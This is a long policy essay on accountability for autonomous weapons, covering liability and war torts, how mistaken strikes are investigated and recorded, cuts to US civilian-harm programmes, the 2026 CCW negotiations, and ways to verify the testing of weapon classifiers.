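In their main reply, Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths will be nobody's fault, and try to show that this can be acceptable. They borrow the engineering idea of a tolerance level, the degree of reliability a system is required to have. An engineer who builds a bridge to withstand the loads and weather specified by regulators has done the job. If the engineer skimps on the concrete and the bridge falls, the engineer is to blame. If a driver takes a 7-tonne lorry over a 5-tonne bridge, the driver is to blame. If a flood expected once in 300 years carries the bridge away, it may be nobody's fault.

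Public authorities would set how reliable an autonomous weapon must be, engineers would have to meet that standard, and commanders would have to use the weapon only in the conditions the standard covers. Each would be to blame for failing in their own task. If they all met the standard and someone was still killed, the death would be tragic, but nobody would be to blame.

The driver's family may not be able to tell from a single strike whether he died from an error that regulators had allowed for or because someone failed. Suppose regulators allow the munition to flag no more than 1 civilian vehicle in 2,000, and the munitions pass 20,000 civilian vehicles over a long campaign. At the permitted rate, they would hit about 10. A count of 12 could easily be chance, but 40 would show that the munition fell short of the standard or that units had used it outside the approved conditions.

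Simpson and Müller require that civilians on the other side face less risk than they would from an all-human army, and that the risk be as low as is technically feasible. They take seriously the objection that autonomous weapons protect one country's soldiers by endangering another country's civilians. In response, they compare the weapon to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam adds a new danger, because it could burst, but the villagers are still safer if it is less likely to drown them than the floods were.

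The comparison works only if somebody measures the total risk. If the munition cuts wrong strikes from 10 to 5 in every 100 attacks, but the army carries out 400 attacks instead of 100 because it no longer loses pilots in them, the civilians face 20 wrong strikes instead of 10. A regulator who looked only at accuracy per attack would report that they were safer.

Another problem is that the state that wants the weapon also sets the standard for it, while the people at risk usually live elsewhere and have no vote in that state. The American Directive gives reviewers no figure for tolerable error, so outsiders could not say whether a particular wrong strike was within tolerance. With a published figure, they could ask for the error counts and blame the engineers, commanders or officials who had failed to meet it.

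The approach leaves the family to bear the loss. But Simpson and Müller suggest that a company may owe compensation for harm it is not to blame for, and give the example of a malaria drug that makes a few patients hallucinate. Crootof also wants to separate payment from blame.

### War torts

A tort is a civil wrong for which an injured person can claim compensation. Crootof observes that international law has an elaborate system for war crimes but almost nothing comparable to tort law. She proposes recognizing "war torts", serious violations of the law of war for which a state is responsible whether or not any individual is guilty of a crime. For autonomous weapons she wants strict liability, so the state that fields the weapon would pay even if it had taken all reasonable care. It could defend itself by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

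Under a negligence rule, the victim bears the costs of a blameless accident, while strict liability shifts them to whoever caused it. The state is in the best position to make the weapon safer, and it has the money. Crootof also suspects that governments resist admitting fault mainly because it sounds like confessing to a crime. The United States offered compensation soon after the airliner was shot down, but rejected accusations that it had committed an atrocity.

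Suppose the state must pay $500,000 for each wrong strike. If 5% of the munition's attacks are wrong, the expected cost is $25,000 per attack, and halving the error rate would save $12.5 million over 1,000 attacks. That gives the army a financial reason to collect more pictures of trucks. Skipping the tests no longer protects anyone from liability, because ignorance is no defence. But a state that values destroying a radar at several million dollars can pay and keep attacking, which is why Crootof would keep criminal law for deliberate and reckless killing.

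Pacholska's analysis exposes a weakness in Crootof's 2016 proposal, which covers serious violations of the law of war. If a reasonable mistake is not a violation, the driver's family would still get nothing. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022), a later article with the same main title, starts from this problem. It argues that the law of armed conflict has a built-in gap because nobody is liable for lawful, unintended harm, however many civilians suffer, and it proposes an international remedy.

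States have been reluctant to accept this kind of legal liability. Crootof cites research that counted more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border environmental damage, few of which had entered into force. As evidence that states might accept liability, she notes that many governments already make voluntary payments to victims. But they may do so because they can stop whenever they like.

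### A gap older than the machines

Pacholska holds, as Crootof does in later work, that the gap existed before autonomous weapons. A pilot who bombs a farm truck after a careful but mistaken identification may be guilty of no crime, the pilot's state may have broken no rule, and the victims' family may get a voluntary payment or nothing. The same is true if a classifier identifies the target instead of the pilot. For Pacholska, the legal question is whether the commander met the duty to verify the target, regardless of whether the wrong information came from an advanced computer or a sentry.

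This is a strong argument against singling out autonomous weapons. It also means that banning them would not help most victims of mistaken attacks. But it is a much weaker reason for complacency, because autonomy could make such cases more common. An army can launch far more munitions than it has pilots. A pilot can at least be asked what the truck looked like, whereas each autonomous launch moves the decisive judgement further from anyone who could be shown to have been careless.

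### The operator who takes the blame

An institution that needs to hold someone responsible may choose the person nearest to the accident, even if that person had little control over the automated system. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, this person can absorb the blame that would otherwise reach the system's designers and managers.

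One accident Crootof discusses is the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. In her account, the aircraft had stalled and the pilots could have recovered. But the stall alarm went silent when the stall became too severe for its settings, and sounded again each time the pilot began to correct it. The pilots did make an error, but the label "pilot error" omits the alarm's role in encouraging it.

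The operator of the supervised munition could be blamed in the same way. In the earlier example, a competent operator's abort command arrived half a second too late. An inquiry could truthfully report that the operator had the power to stop the attack and failed to use it in time. That would blame the operator for the designers' failure to allow enough time.

Sparrow thinks it would be unjust to hold a commanding officer responsible for what a truly autonomous machine does, but that holding nobody responsible would wrong the people it killed. Pacholska thinks it unfair to court-martial a commander if a complex, fully autonomous weapon passed its legal review and then malfunctioned in conditions like those it was tested in. For future weapons that could rewrite their own rules, she suggests treating the weapon as an agent of the state, so that the state would be responsible without anyone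 having to show that the commander was at fault.

Tests can protect operators from unfair blame if armies test people as well as machines. If trained operators miss four in ten planted errors because the weapon dives too fast, missing one in combat is not a sign of carelessness, and the inquiry should turn to whoever approved a weapon that depended on operators to catch its errors. If operators catch nearly all the planted errors, and the one on duty missed a real error while looking at a phone, that operator is to blame. Similarly, a rule that names an accountable commander for each attack is fair only if that commander has seen the test results and can refuse to launch.

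## How would anyone find out what went wrong?

An inquiry into the strike on the truck would depend mainly on records that people made before the launch, because the munition destroyed its own camera, computer and memory on impact. With good records, investigators could narrow the cause to one or two likely faults. Engineers would need those records to know what to repair, and a court would need them to tell whether the commander had been reckless or unlucky.

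### What an investigator would look for

| Evidence | What it would help to establish | Where it might survive |
|---|---|---|
| Camera pictures from the last seconds | Whether smoke, glare or blur hid the truck's shape | Nowhere, unless the munition transmitted them |
| The classifier's label and confidence score | Whether the classifier mistook the truck for a target | Nowhere, unless the munition transmitted them |
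| Software version | Whether testers had ever tried this version | The launch computer and the manufacturer |
| Area, time limit and target types | Whether the operator kept to the approved use | The launch computer |
| Orders and reconnaissance | What the commander knew about traffic | Headquarters |
| Test record for the same conditions | Whether anybody already knew of the fault | The testers and the manufacturer |

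The same wreck could have several explanations. The classifier may have mistaken the truck for a radar vehicle, a jammer may have thrown off the munition's position estimate so that it searched the wrong road, or the operator may have typed the wrong coordinates. Each explanation calls for a different repair and points to a different person. The pictures and classifier scores would help most in choosing between them, but they are also the evidence most likely to be lost.

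Fragments sometimes help, as they did in Zaporizhzhia. But if the enemy holds the valley, the enemy collects the fragments.

### Saving some of the evidence

The munition could transmit a record before impact. A text record of the label, score, position and time might be 1,000 bytes, which a slow link of 100 kilobits per second would carry in less than a tenth of a second. A 100-kilobyte compressed picture would take 8 seconds, most of a 10-second dive, so the munition should send the text first.

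The munition is out of contact with its launching unit, so someone else has to receive the signal. A relay aircraft might still pick it up. Jamming works by overwhelming a receiver, so a jammer beside the target can block the munition's reception without affecting an aircraft far away.

A protected recorder is harder to fit. Airliner recorders have to survive a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour at 1,100°C. They typically weigh 4 or 5 kilograms, about as much as a Molniya's explosive load. The munition could instead drop a small memory capsule before it dives. The enemy might find the capsule first, so the munition should encrypt the log with a key that cannot decrypt it.

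The cheapest remedy is to archive the mission file at launch. The launch computer would save the limits, the target list, the operator's entries and a full copy of the software, along with a cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from the software's contents. Changing even one character of the software changes the hash, so investigators can check that they have the version used in flight.

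Engineers can then replay the attack in a simulator. They rebuild the scene from satellite pictures, weather reports and the position of the sun, then run the archived software through the approach many times with small variations. If the software flags the truck in 300 of 1,000 passes, when it normally flags 1 civilian vehicle in 2,000, a recognition error becomes the leading explanation. If it never flags the truck, either something else went wrong or the simulated scene is missing whatever caused the mistake, such as a shadow or smoke. A transmitted picture would remove most of that doubt, because the engineers could give the classifier what the camera recorded.

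### A score is not an explanation

Suppose the log contains the entry "radar vehicle, 0.93". This shows that the classifier made the mistake, but not why. In a program with written rules, an engineer can trace which rule produced the result. A learned classifier computes its score with millions of multiplications and additions, and an engineer could print them all out without discovering that the concrete under the truck had mattered.

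To find that out, investigators have to experiment. They might replace the concrete in the picture with dirt and run the classifier again, then restore the concrete and remove the truck's roof rack. If the score falls to 0.20 without the concrete but only to 0.91 without the rack, the concrete is more likely the cause in this picture. To learn whether concrete causes the same error with other trucks, they would need photographs of perhaps 200 trucks on concrete and the same trucks on dirt.

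Some tools highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced a score, which is quicker but less dependable. Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that several of these tools highlighted much the same areas even after the researchers scrambled the model's settings.

This makes one proposed American rule hard to apply. Senator Mark Kelly's June 2026 bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require autonomous weapons to record target-selection data, "decision logic" and operators' actions in enough detail for a review after an attack. A radar seeker's decision logic is a list of signals and thresholds, but the nearest equivalent for the munition is a copy of its classifier. Investigators could use that copy to replay the decision, but it would not explain the result.

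The duty also applies only "to the maximum extent practicable". A manufacturer could argue that a weapon that blows itself up cannot practicably keep records. Congress could close that gap by requiring an archived mission file for every launch, since the file stays on the ground.

### A repository for failures and near misses

Kelly's bill would also create a central repository for incidents involving autonomous weapons and military AI. Units would have to report malfunctions that affect the use of force, unexpected behaviour, and failures in how people and machines work together that weaken control. They would also have to report cases in which a weapon selected a target against the commander's intent, even if the weapon did not attack. The Pentagon would analyse the reports for trends, share the findings and give the defence committees a classified briefing at least twice a year.

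Near misses are useful because they are more common than accidents. Suppose the munition dives when its classifier's score reaches 0.9. If 1 civilian vehicle in 2,000 scores that high, and ten times as many score between 0.8 and 0.9, the army should expect about 3 wrong dives and 30 near misses over 6,000 civilian vehicles. If 20 of those 30 vehicles were standing on concrete, an analyst could spot the fault before it killed many people. But the army has to get the scores back, either from munitions that found nothing and landed disarmed or from a reusable drone carrying the same camera and software.

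Reports also depend on people who may fear blame. The bill requires the Pentagon to model the repository on aviation safety reporting where practicable, and separately requires a way for operators to raise concerns about reliability without reprisal. NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots since 1976, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the regulator that could suspend their licences. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report to NASA within ten days. Kelly's repository would have no outside body collecting reports, because the defence secretary would run it.

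The repository in the Senate committee's draft defence bill probably comes from the bill that Kelly wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Arms Control Association traces substantial parts of the committee's text to that bill, and the Coons–Reed bill contained neither the repository nor the recording duty. The House passed its own version of the defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, the House version includes a department-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and the Senate had failed to open debate on its version a week earlier. Both chambers' drafts include some form of incident reporting, but neither form is law.

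### What civil aviation does differently

Under international aviation rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, neither runs nor regulates airlines, and it publishes its findings. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, searchers took almost two years to recover its flight recorders. French investigators then published a report that other airlines and manufacturers could use. It included what the pilots had said and what their instruments had shown.

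An army that investigates the truck strike is examining its own orders, its own tests and a weapon it may want to buy more of. It also has good reasons for secrecy. If it announced that concrete causes the classifier to make errors, the enemy could park old trucks on concrete slabs as decoys. Publishing the test record would reveal the weather in which the munition performs worst, and publishing the reconnaissance might expose its source.

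Secrecy therefore prevents other armies that own the same munition from learning about the fault and the driver's family from checking the army's account. Secrecy is harder to justify for the basic facts, because the army could reveal that its munition killed a civilian, whether the launch kept within the approved limits and whether it has suspended the weapon, without revealing how to deceive the camera. Britain published its inquiry into the Tornado shootdown while its forces were still in Iraq. An outside investigator with security clearance could read the withheld material and report whether the public summary was fair.

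Aviation also shows how investigators can learn from an accident without ruling out punishment. After a serious accident, the US Air Force normally holds two inquiries. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use their statements to discipline anyone. A separate legal board gathers evidence that the service can publish and use against people. For the truck, both boards could use the mission file, the software and the test record. The tester who skipped the smoke trials could admit it in confidence to the safety board, while the legal board would have to use the documents to prove that the trials were skipped.

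### Who investigates civilian deaths now

Under Pentagon policy, an allegation of civilian harm gets an initial review. If it looks credible, the military then assesses whether American forces more likely than not caused the harm. Commanders can appoint an officer to investigate more fully.

The specialists who support this work also try to prevent harm, for example by watching who enters and leaves a building to establish whether it is a headquarters or a school, as Fadel and Bowman (2026) explain in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the 2022 strategy behind the programme called for real-time mapping of where civilians are.

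In March 2025 Pentagon leaders moved to shut the programme down. It had dozens of staff working alongside commanders around the world and a centre, overseen by the army, that set out best practice. Horton, Kelly and Lamothe (2025) noted in *Pentagon moves to gut operations focused on reducing civilian harm* that formally closing the centre would need Congress's approval. The Pentagon instead cut the centre's staff from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to an unreleased report described by Turse (2026) in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. Fadel and Bowman report that the number of specialists across the whole department fell from more than 150 to about two dozen.

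Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* reports that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, went from ten civilian harm specialists to one. A ProPublica reporter told NPR that the command had lost them all. Fadel and Bowman's sources described scores of incidents from the war with Iran that deserved at least an initial review, though many were Israeli strikes that Israel would review itself. If Central Command had to review 30 of the incidents and each took a specialist a week, ten people would finish in three weeks and one person in seven months.

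The centre also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records. Losing it would matter especially for autonomous weapons, because a fault shared by every copy would show up as similar strikes in different places. An analyst with records of six wrong strikes might notice that five of the vehicles hit had stood on concrete, but six officers who each investigated one strike probably would not.

The most serious recent case is the American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Officials told Turse that the centre's remaining staff may not investigate it. At the end of August, six months after the strike, Central Command said its own investigation was still under way. Truthout identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that flies to a target people have chosen, and mentions reports that AI software helped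 to choose this target. Outsiders cannot check those reports until the military publishes its findings. Investigators of such a strike would need details of the software's version, inputs and recommendations as much as details of the munition.

The Pentagon has also turned to software for some assessment work. A defence official claimed that the Maven targeting system gives civilians a "better layer of protection", according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. Software may well help planners map where civilians live, but it is a poor substitute for an investigator because it cannot interview survivors. If the same system supplied wrong information before a strike, it might also repeat the error afterwards.

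The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, but that count left out its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Any official count also depends on someone receiving and assessing the reports. Truthout reports that when the monitoring group Airwars tried to submit evidence to Southern Command, which directs the boat strikes, the command replied that it had no infrastructure to handle it.

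The cuts may be partly reversed. Rose and Allam (2026) revealed in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program* that senior officers had advised defence secretary Pete Hegseth to keep the programme. A proposal would restore the staff to about 70, but Hegseth had not approved it by 31 August. The Senate's draft defence bill includes a section on reporting progress under the department's civilian-harm instruction, according to the contents list in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026).

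The Netherlands gives more of the work to outsiders. Dutch forces report their uses of force to civilian public prosecutors, who decide whether to open a criminal investigation. In the country's best-known case, a Dutch F-16 bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, in June 2015, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. Even with this system, the government publicly confirmed its role only in 2019, after journalists had exposed it. An outside commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, published its findings in January 2025. Weeks later, at an air base, the defence ministry found footage it had believed lost. Independence helped to get the facts published, but the commission still depended on the ministry to keep and find its recordings.

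### From one finding to a changed weapon

Suppose the investigators in the truck case have the mission file and one transmitted picture, and their experiments suggest that the concrete caused the classifier's error. The army should immediately stop launches near paved areas, because every copy of the munition has the same classifier. Testers then photograph civilian vehicles on concrete and find that the classifier flags 1 in 50 of them, compared with 1 in 2,000 elsewhere.

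The approved error rate was therefore wrong for many places. The classifier flags about 1 civilian vehicle in 680 where 5% of them stand on concrete, and about 1 in 98 where half of them do. Officials can now replace a vague warning about towns with a limit based on how much of the search area is paved.

Engineers add pictures of trucks on concrete and retrain the classifier. Testers then run the new version on about 6,000 new pictures of such trucks, the number they need to rule out a false-flag rate of 1 in 2,000. They also repeat the older tests. Kelly's bill would require retesting after any significant software update or change in operating environment. If the new version still fails, the army can restrict the munition to unpaved desert or withdraw it.

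Because of the same finding, legal investigators can now ask whether anyone had tested trucks on concrete and who knew the result. Even if nobody had thought of concrete before the strike, anyone who approves the old version for use in a town after the finding cannot claim they didn't know about the problem.

Self-driving cars have already been through this sequence. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, California suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Because regulators were independent of Cruise, they could demand the car's recordings, which helped engineers correct the software and helped the authorities show what the company had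 left out.

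## What have states agreed about testing and accountability?

States have agreed that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for what these weapons do, but they have not agreed on how much testing the weapons need. No international body can demand an army's recordings after a mistaken strike, the way American regulators could demand recordings from Cruise.

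### A forum in which any member can refuse

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. States add protocols to it on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The latest protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and moved the work to a formal group of governmental experts in 2017 (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

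The CCW works by consensus, so any party that dislikes a clause can block the whole text until the others weaken it. By September 2026, 70 of the 128 parties wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but under the consensus rule a majority was not enough to start negotiations. The benefit of the rule is that any text that passes has the agreement of the states that build the most advanced weapons.

### What they had agreed by 2023

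In 2019 the parties adopted 11 guiding principles. The central one, quoted in Work's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), is that "human responsibility" for decisions on the use of weapons "must be retained", because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. Another repeats the duty to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. A third holds that designing, developing, testing and deploying a weapon should include risk assessments and measures to reduce risk.

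These principles require little of an army that has doubts about its weapon. It could record that the hypothetical munition may mistake trucks for radar vehicles, add a warning to the manual, and claim to have assessed and reduced the risk.

The group's 2023 report called on states to limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, and to train operators adequately, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. Under the report, states must not deploy a weapon that cannot comply with international law.

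### The elements of September 2026

The parties then gave the experts three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The experts were to draft the contents of an agreement before anyone decided whether it would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, supplied the draft. On the last evening, Friday 4 September 2026, he proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and the members adopted the text during the night.

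The elements cover weapons like the invented munition. Before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch said the group understood "specific group of targets" to mean targets chosen by the people planning or carrying out the attack, much as in the American Directive. A weapon that chooses its own targets within a class, such as mobile radar vehicles, therefore falls under the description.

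The description is less clear about networks. Earlier drafts required a weapon's components to be "functionally integrated", but the adopted wording only requires them to operate together. Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the combination of components may therefore change from one attack to the next, with one sensor finding the target, another confirming it and a third machine firing. In den Bosch maintained that the new wording means the same as the old. If Sari is right, a combination might not exist until the battle starts, so testers could not test it beforehand.

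The clause on predictability was cut back the most. The July draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the ICRC urged states to keep those requirements. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that certain states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes, and that the final version mentions none of the four. According to in den Bosch's later summary for a preparatory meeting recorded by the United Nations, the measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

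He had already softened the part about understanding. On 3 September he told delegates that an understanding "is difficult to ensure", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), so the text would ensure only that the matter "can be understood". A manufacturer could satisfy that wording by supplying a report on the classifier's errors, whether or not the commander read it.

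The objectors had a reasonable point about some of the deleted words. Delegations complained that the terms had no agreed meaning in the law of war, and a strict duty to explain each decision might rule out every learned classifier. Deleting the reference to reliability is harder to defend, because testers can measure reliability.

The July draft called for evaluation in "realistic and variable operational environments". Human Rights Watch does not list testing among the deletions, and in den Bosch described a broad range of measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. However, the final text no longer refers to design and development, the stages at which engineers can repair a fault most cheaply. Neither the ICRC's account of the draft nor in den Bosch's summary of the result mentions a maximum error rate, a minimum number of trials or a duty to share the results. An army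 that flew the munition 30 times in good weather and one that tested its classifier on 6,000 varied pictures could both report that they had tested it.

The legal weight of these measures was in dispute before the final session. The March draft introduced them as steps states would take "in addition to their legal obligations". In *Box IV* (2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots asked the group to delete that phrase because it wanted the measures to become part of a binding treaty.

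Training has the same weakness as testing, since the 2023 report sets no standard for what counts as "adequate". But training would be easier to check than testing, because foreign observers could watch operators respond to planted errors in an exercise without seeing any code.

Negotiators had long used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to describe human involvement. Brazil called it an elegant way to reflect that the control needed depends on the weapon, the place and the mission, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The adopted text requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States had sought flexibility on this subject. Turkey stated for the record that the wording of the adopted text creates no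 new legal standard and does not require constant, direct control. On that reading, an operator may send the munition out of radio contact for 30 minutes.

The accountability measures repeat much of what states accepted in 2019. Armenia's delegate was pleased that the draft of 3 September still included "a responsible human chain of command and control", and the guiding principles already contained nearly the same phrase. Such a chain identifies who gave the order, but it does not help much if nobody knows what the munition's camera recorded. A duty of traceability might have led states to keep the mission files and software versions that an inquiry needs. In den Bosch's summary mentions no duty to investigate a wrong strike, publish the findings or compensate a victim's family.

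Turkey also declared that every "must" in the text reflects only obligations a state already has. Two states can therefore accept the same sentence while believing it requires different things of them.

### What the November conference decided

The elements went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. The parties agreed that the expert group should develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons during 2027 and 2028, but did not agree to make it legally binding. According to Anews, the group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

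Some delegations objected to the verb "negotiate", the conference president explained, so the members settled on a weaker one, which Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* translates as "develop". Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who prepared this part of the conference, had proposed in October that states negotiate for 15 days in each of the two years and finish a "draft protocol" by 2028. Seven countries, led by Brazil and Austria among others, had wanted the draft in 2027.

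Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. She was disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states apply the existing convention. That failure matters for any future rule on testing, because the members could not discuss compliance with existing rules.

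### Counting the supporters

On 29 October 2026, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Løvold reports that the resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems".

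General Assembly resolutions cannot oblige the CCW's members to negotiate. The 163 votes also do not amount to 163 governments in favour of a treaty, since "an instrument" could be a set of voluntary guidelines. Narrower questions drew fewer supporters:

| Date | What the states supported | Number |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Negotiating in the CCW on the basis of the draft elements | 42 |
| September 2026 | Moving to negotiations on binding rules | 76 |
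| October 2026 | The First Committee resolution on "an instrument" | 163 |
| November 2026 | A legally binding instrument | 98 |

The last figure is the Stop Killer Robots campaign's own count, from *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The groups also differ, because some states that vote in the General Assembly do not belong to the CCW.

### What the main parties want

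The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. The treaty would restrict other autonomous weapons, partly by limiting their targets to objects that are military by nature. Drafts up to December 2025 included that limit, but the July draft left it out and did not prohibit weapons that target people. The ICRC's proposed wording would forbid any weapon designed or used so that a person's presence, proximity or contact triggers it. The ICRC fears that such weapons would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

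Outsiders could check compliance with the ban on targeting people more easily than with the ban on unpredictable weapons. Investigators who recover a munition can check whether its target list includes people; those in Zaporizhzhia found a list of objects to attack. A later update could add people, but investigators who found that version would have clear evidence of a breach. A target list would not show whether a weapon is unpredictable, and unless a treaty set a way to measure predictability, each government could declare its own weapons predictable enough.

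Austria, Brazil and the other states that want a treaty argue that national rules will diverge. Austria warned the September preparatory meeting of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" and predicted that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes. These states could leave the CCW and write a treaty among themselves, as states did for cluster munitions in 2008. That would avoid the veto, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

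The United States holds that existing law is enough, and prefers voluntary guidance to a protocol. Officials can revise guidance when testing methods improve, whereas changing a CCW protocol requires consensus. But a government is most likely to skip trials when it is in a hurry, and it can ignore guidance that is voluntary.

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It accepts that people must control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. It also says autonomous weapons have advantages for complying with the law of war. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberately obstructing the November talks and thought the American delegates had looked for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of a Guardian report. The same account lists European and NATO states among those open to a protocol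 but also names Britain, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement, so it is unreliable on those three countries' positions.

In a brief statement in September, China supported "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the Convention" and hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept. Its 2022 working paper was more specific. It separated acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones, which it described as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in their effects, and able to learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would be very narrow. The invented munition kills the driver of the truck, but it would fall outside the ban because it has a frozen classifier and a time limit.

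### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, outside the CCW. By late 2024, about 58 states had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not. The declaration is voluntary and covers military AI in general, including software that only recommends targets.

Its language on testing is more useful to an engineer than what remains of the September elements. States that endorse it undertake to clearly define each system's use, test it rigorously for that use, and keep testing it throughout its life. For systems that keep learning, they should monitor whether critical safety features have deteriorated. They should also be able to detect unintended behaviour and respond, for example by switching the system off. If the army followed this guidance, it would have to state that the munition's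 classifier was meant for open desert and retest it after each update.

On accountability, the declaration calls for a responsible human chain of command and for senior officials to oversee the most consequential systems. It also calls for methods, data and documentation that a state's own defence personnel can audit, but it does not give foreign governments or victims' families the same access. It creates no inspectors and does not require states to report, so a government can endorse it without outsiders learning whether its practice has changed.

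### Checking a rival's tests

Arms-control inspectors have usually checked things they could see, as when American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles. But an inspector cannot tell by looking at an autonomous weapon how often it mistakes a truck for a radar vehicle, or whether the latest software update changed that error rate. Governments will not hand over the software either, because an enemy who had it could search for a paint pattern that defeats it. Turkey, where the Kargu-2 is made, insisted in September that nothing in the elements should require states to share source code or training data.

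One approach is to test the munition's classifier without revealing its code to the inspectors. The inspecting state brings 6,000 pictures of civilian vehicles that the developer has never seen. The developer runs them through the classifier on a sealed computer, which reports only how many the classifier flagged. If it flagged none, the inspectors can be fairly sure that it wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 2,000 civilian vehicles when the vehicles and conditions are like those in the pictures. The inspectors must also include pictures of radar vehicles, because a classifier that never flags anything would pass the test on civilian vehicles.

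The developer could cheat by running a more cautious program than the one in its weapons. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Cheating would be harder if the developer first gave the inspectors a cryptographic hash of the classifier. The inspectors could then pick munitions from the army's stores and check that the software in each has the same hash. If 10% of a large stock carried different software, a random sample of 29 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those munitions.

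For this, the inspectors need a reading device that both sides trust, since the munition's own computer could report a false hash. They also need to know the army has shown them its whole stock. Software is also easy to replace, so the army could load another version after they leave.

Cryptography can reduce the need for a sealed computer. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer proves mathematically that a particular program produced a particular result, without revealing the program. Researchers have built such proofs for image classifiers, although producing one takes far more computation than running the classifier. The proof would show that the classifier matching the hash flagged none of the 6,000 pictures, but not that the pictures resembled the valley or that the munition's real camera would take pictures as clear.

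Live demonstrations would include the camera and the aircraft. Inspectors could choose the weather, the route and the civilian vehicles on the day, so that the army could not rehearse. But they could not watch enough flights to show that a failure is rare, and a potential enemy would learn something from each flight about how to fool the weapon. States at war with each other would be very unlikely to agree to such demonstrations.

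Customers have much better prospects. A country that wants to buy the munition can make the sale depend on testing it with its own secret pictures and choosing the conditions for its own test flights. Parties to Additional Protocol I must review the weapon's legality anyway. Several buyers could share one set of tests and the cost of a test range. A manufacturer that refused would lose the orders, and the buyers wouldn't need consensus in Geneva.
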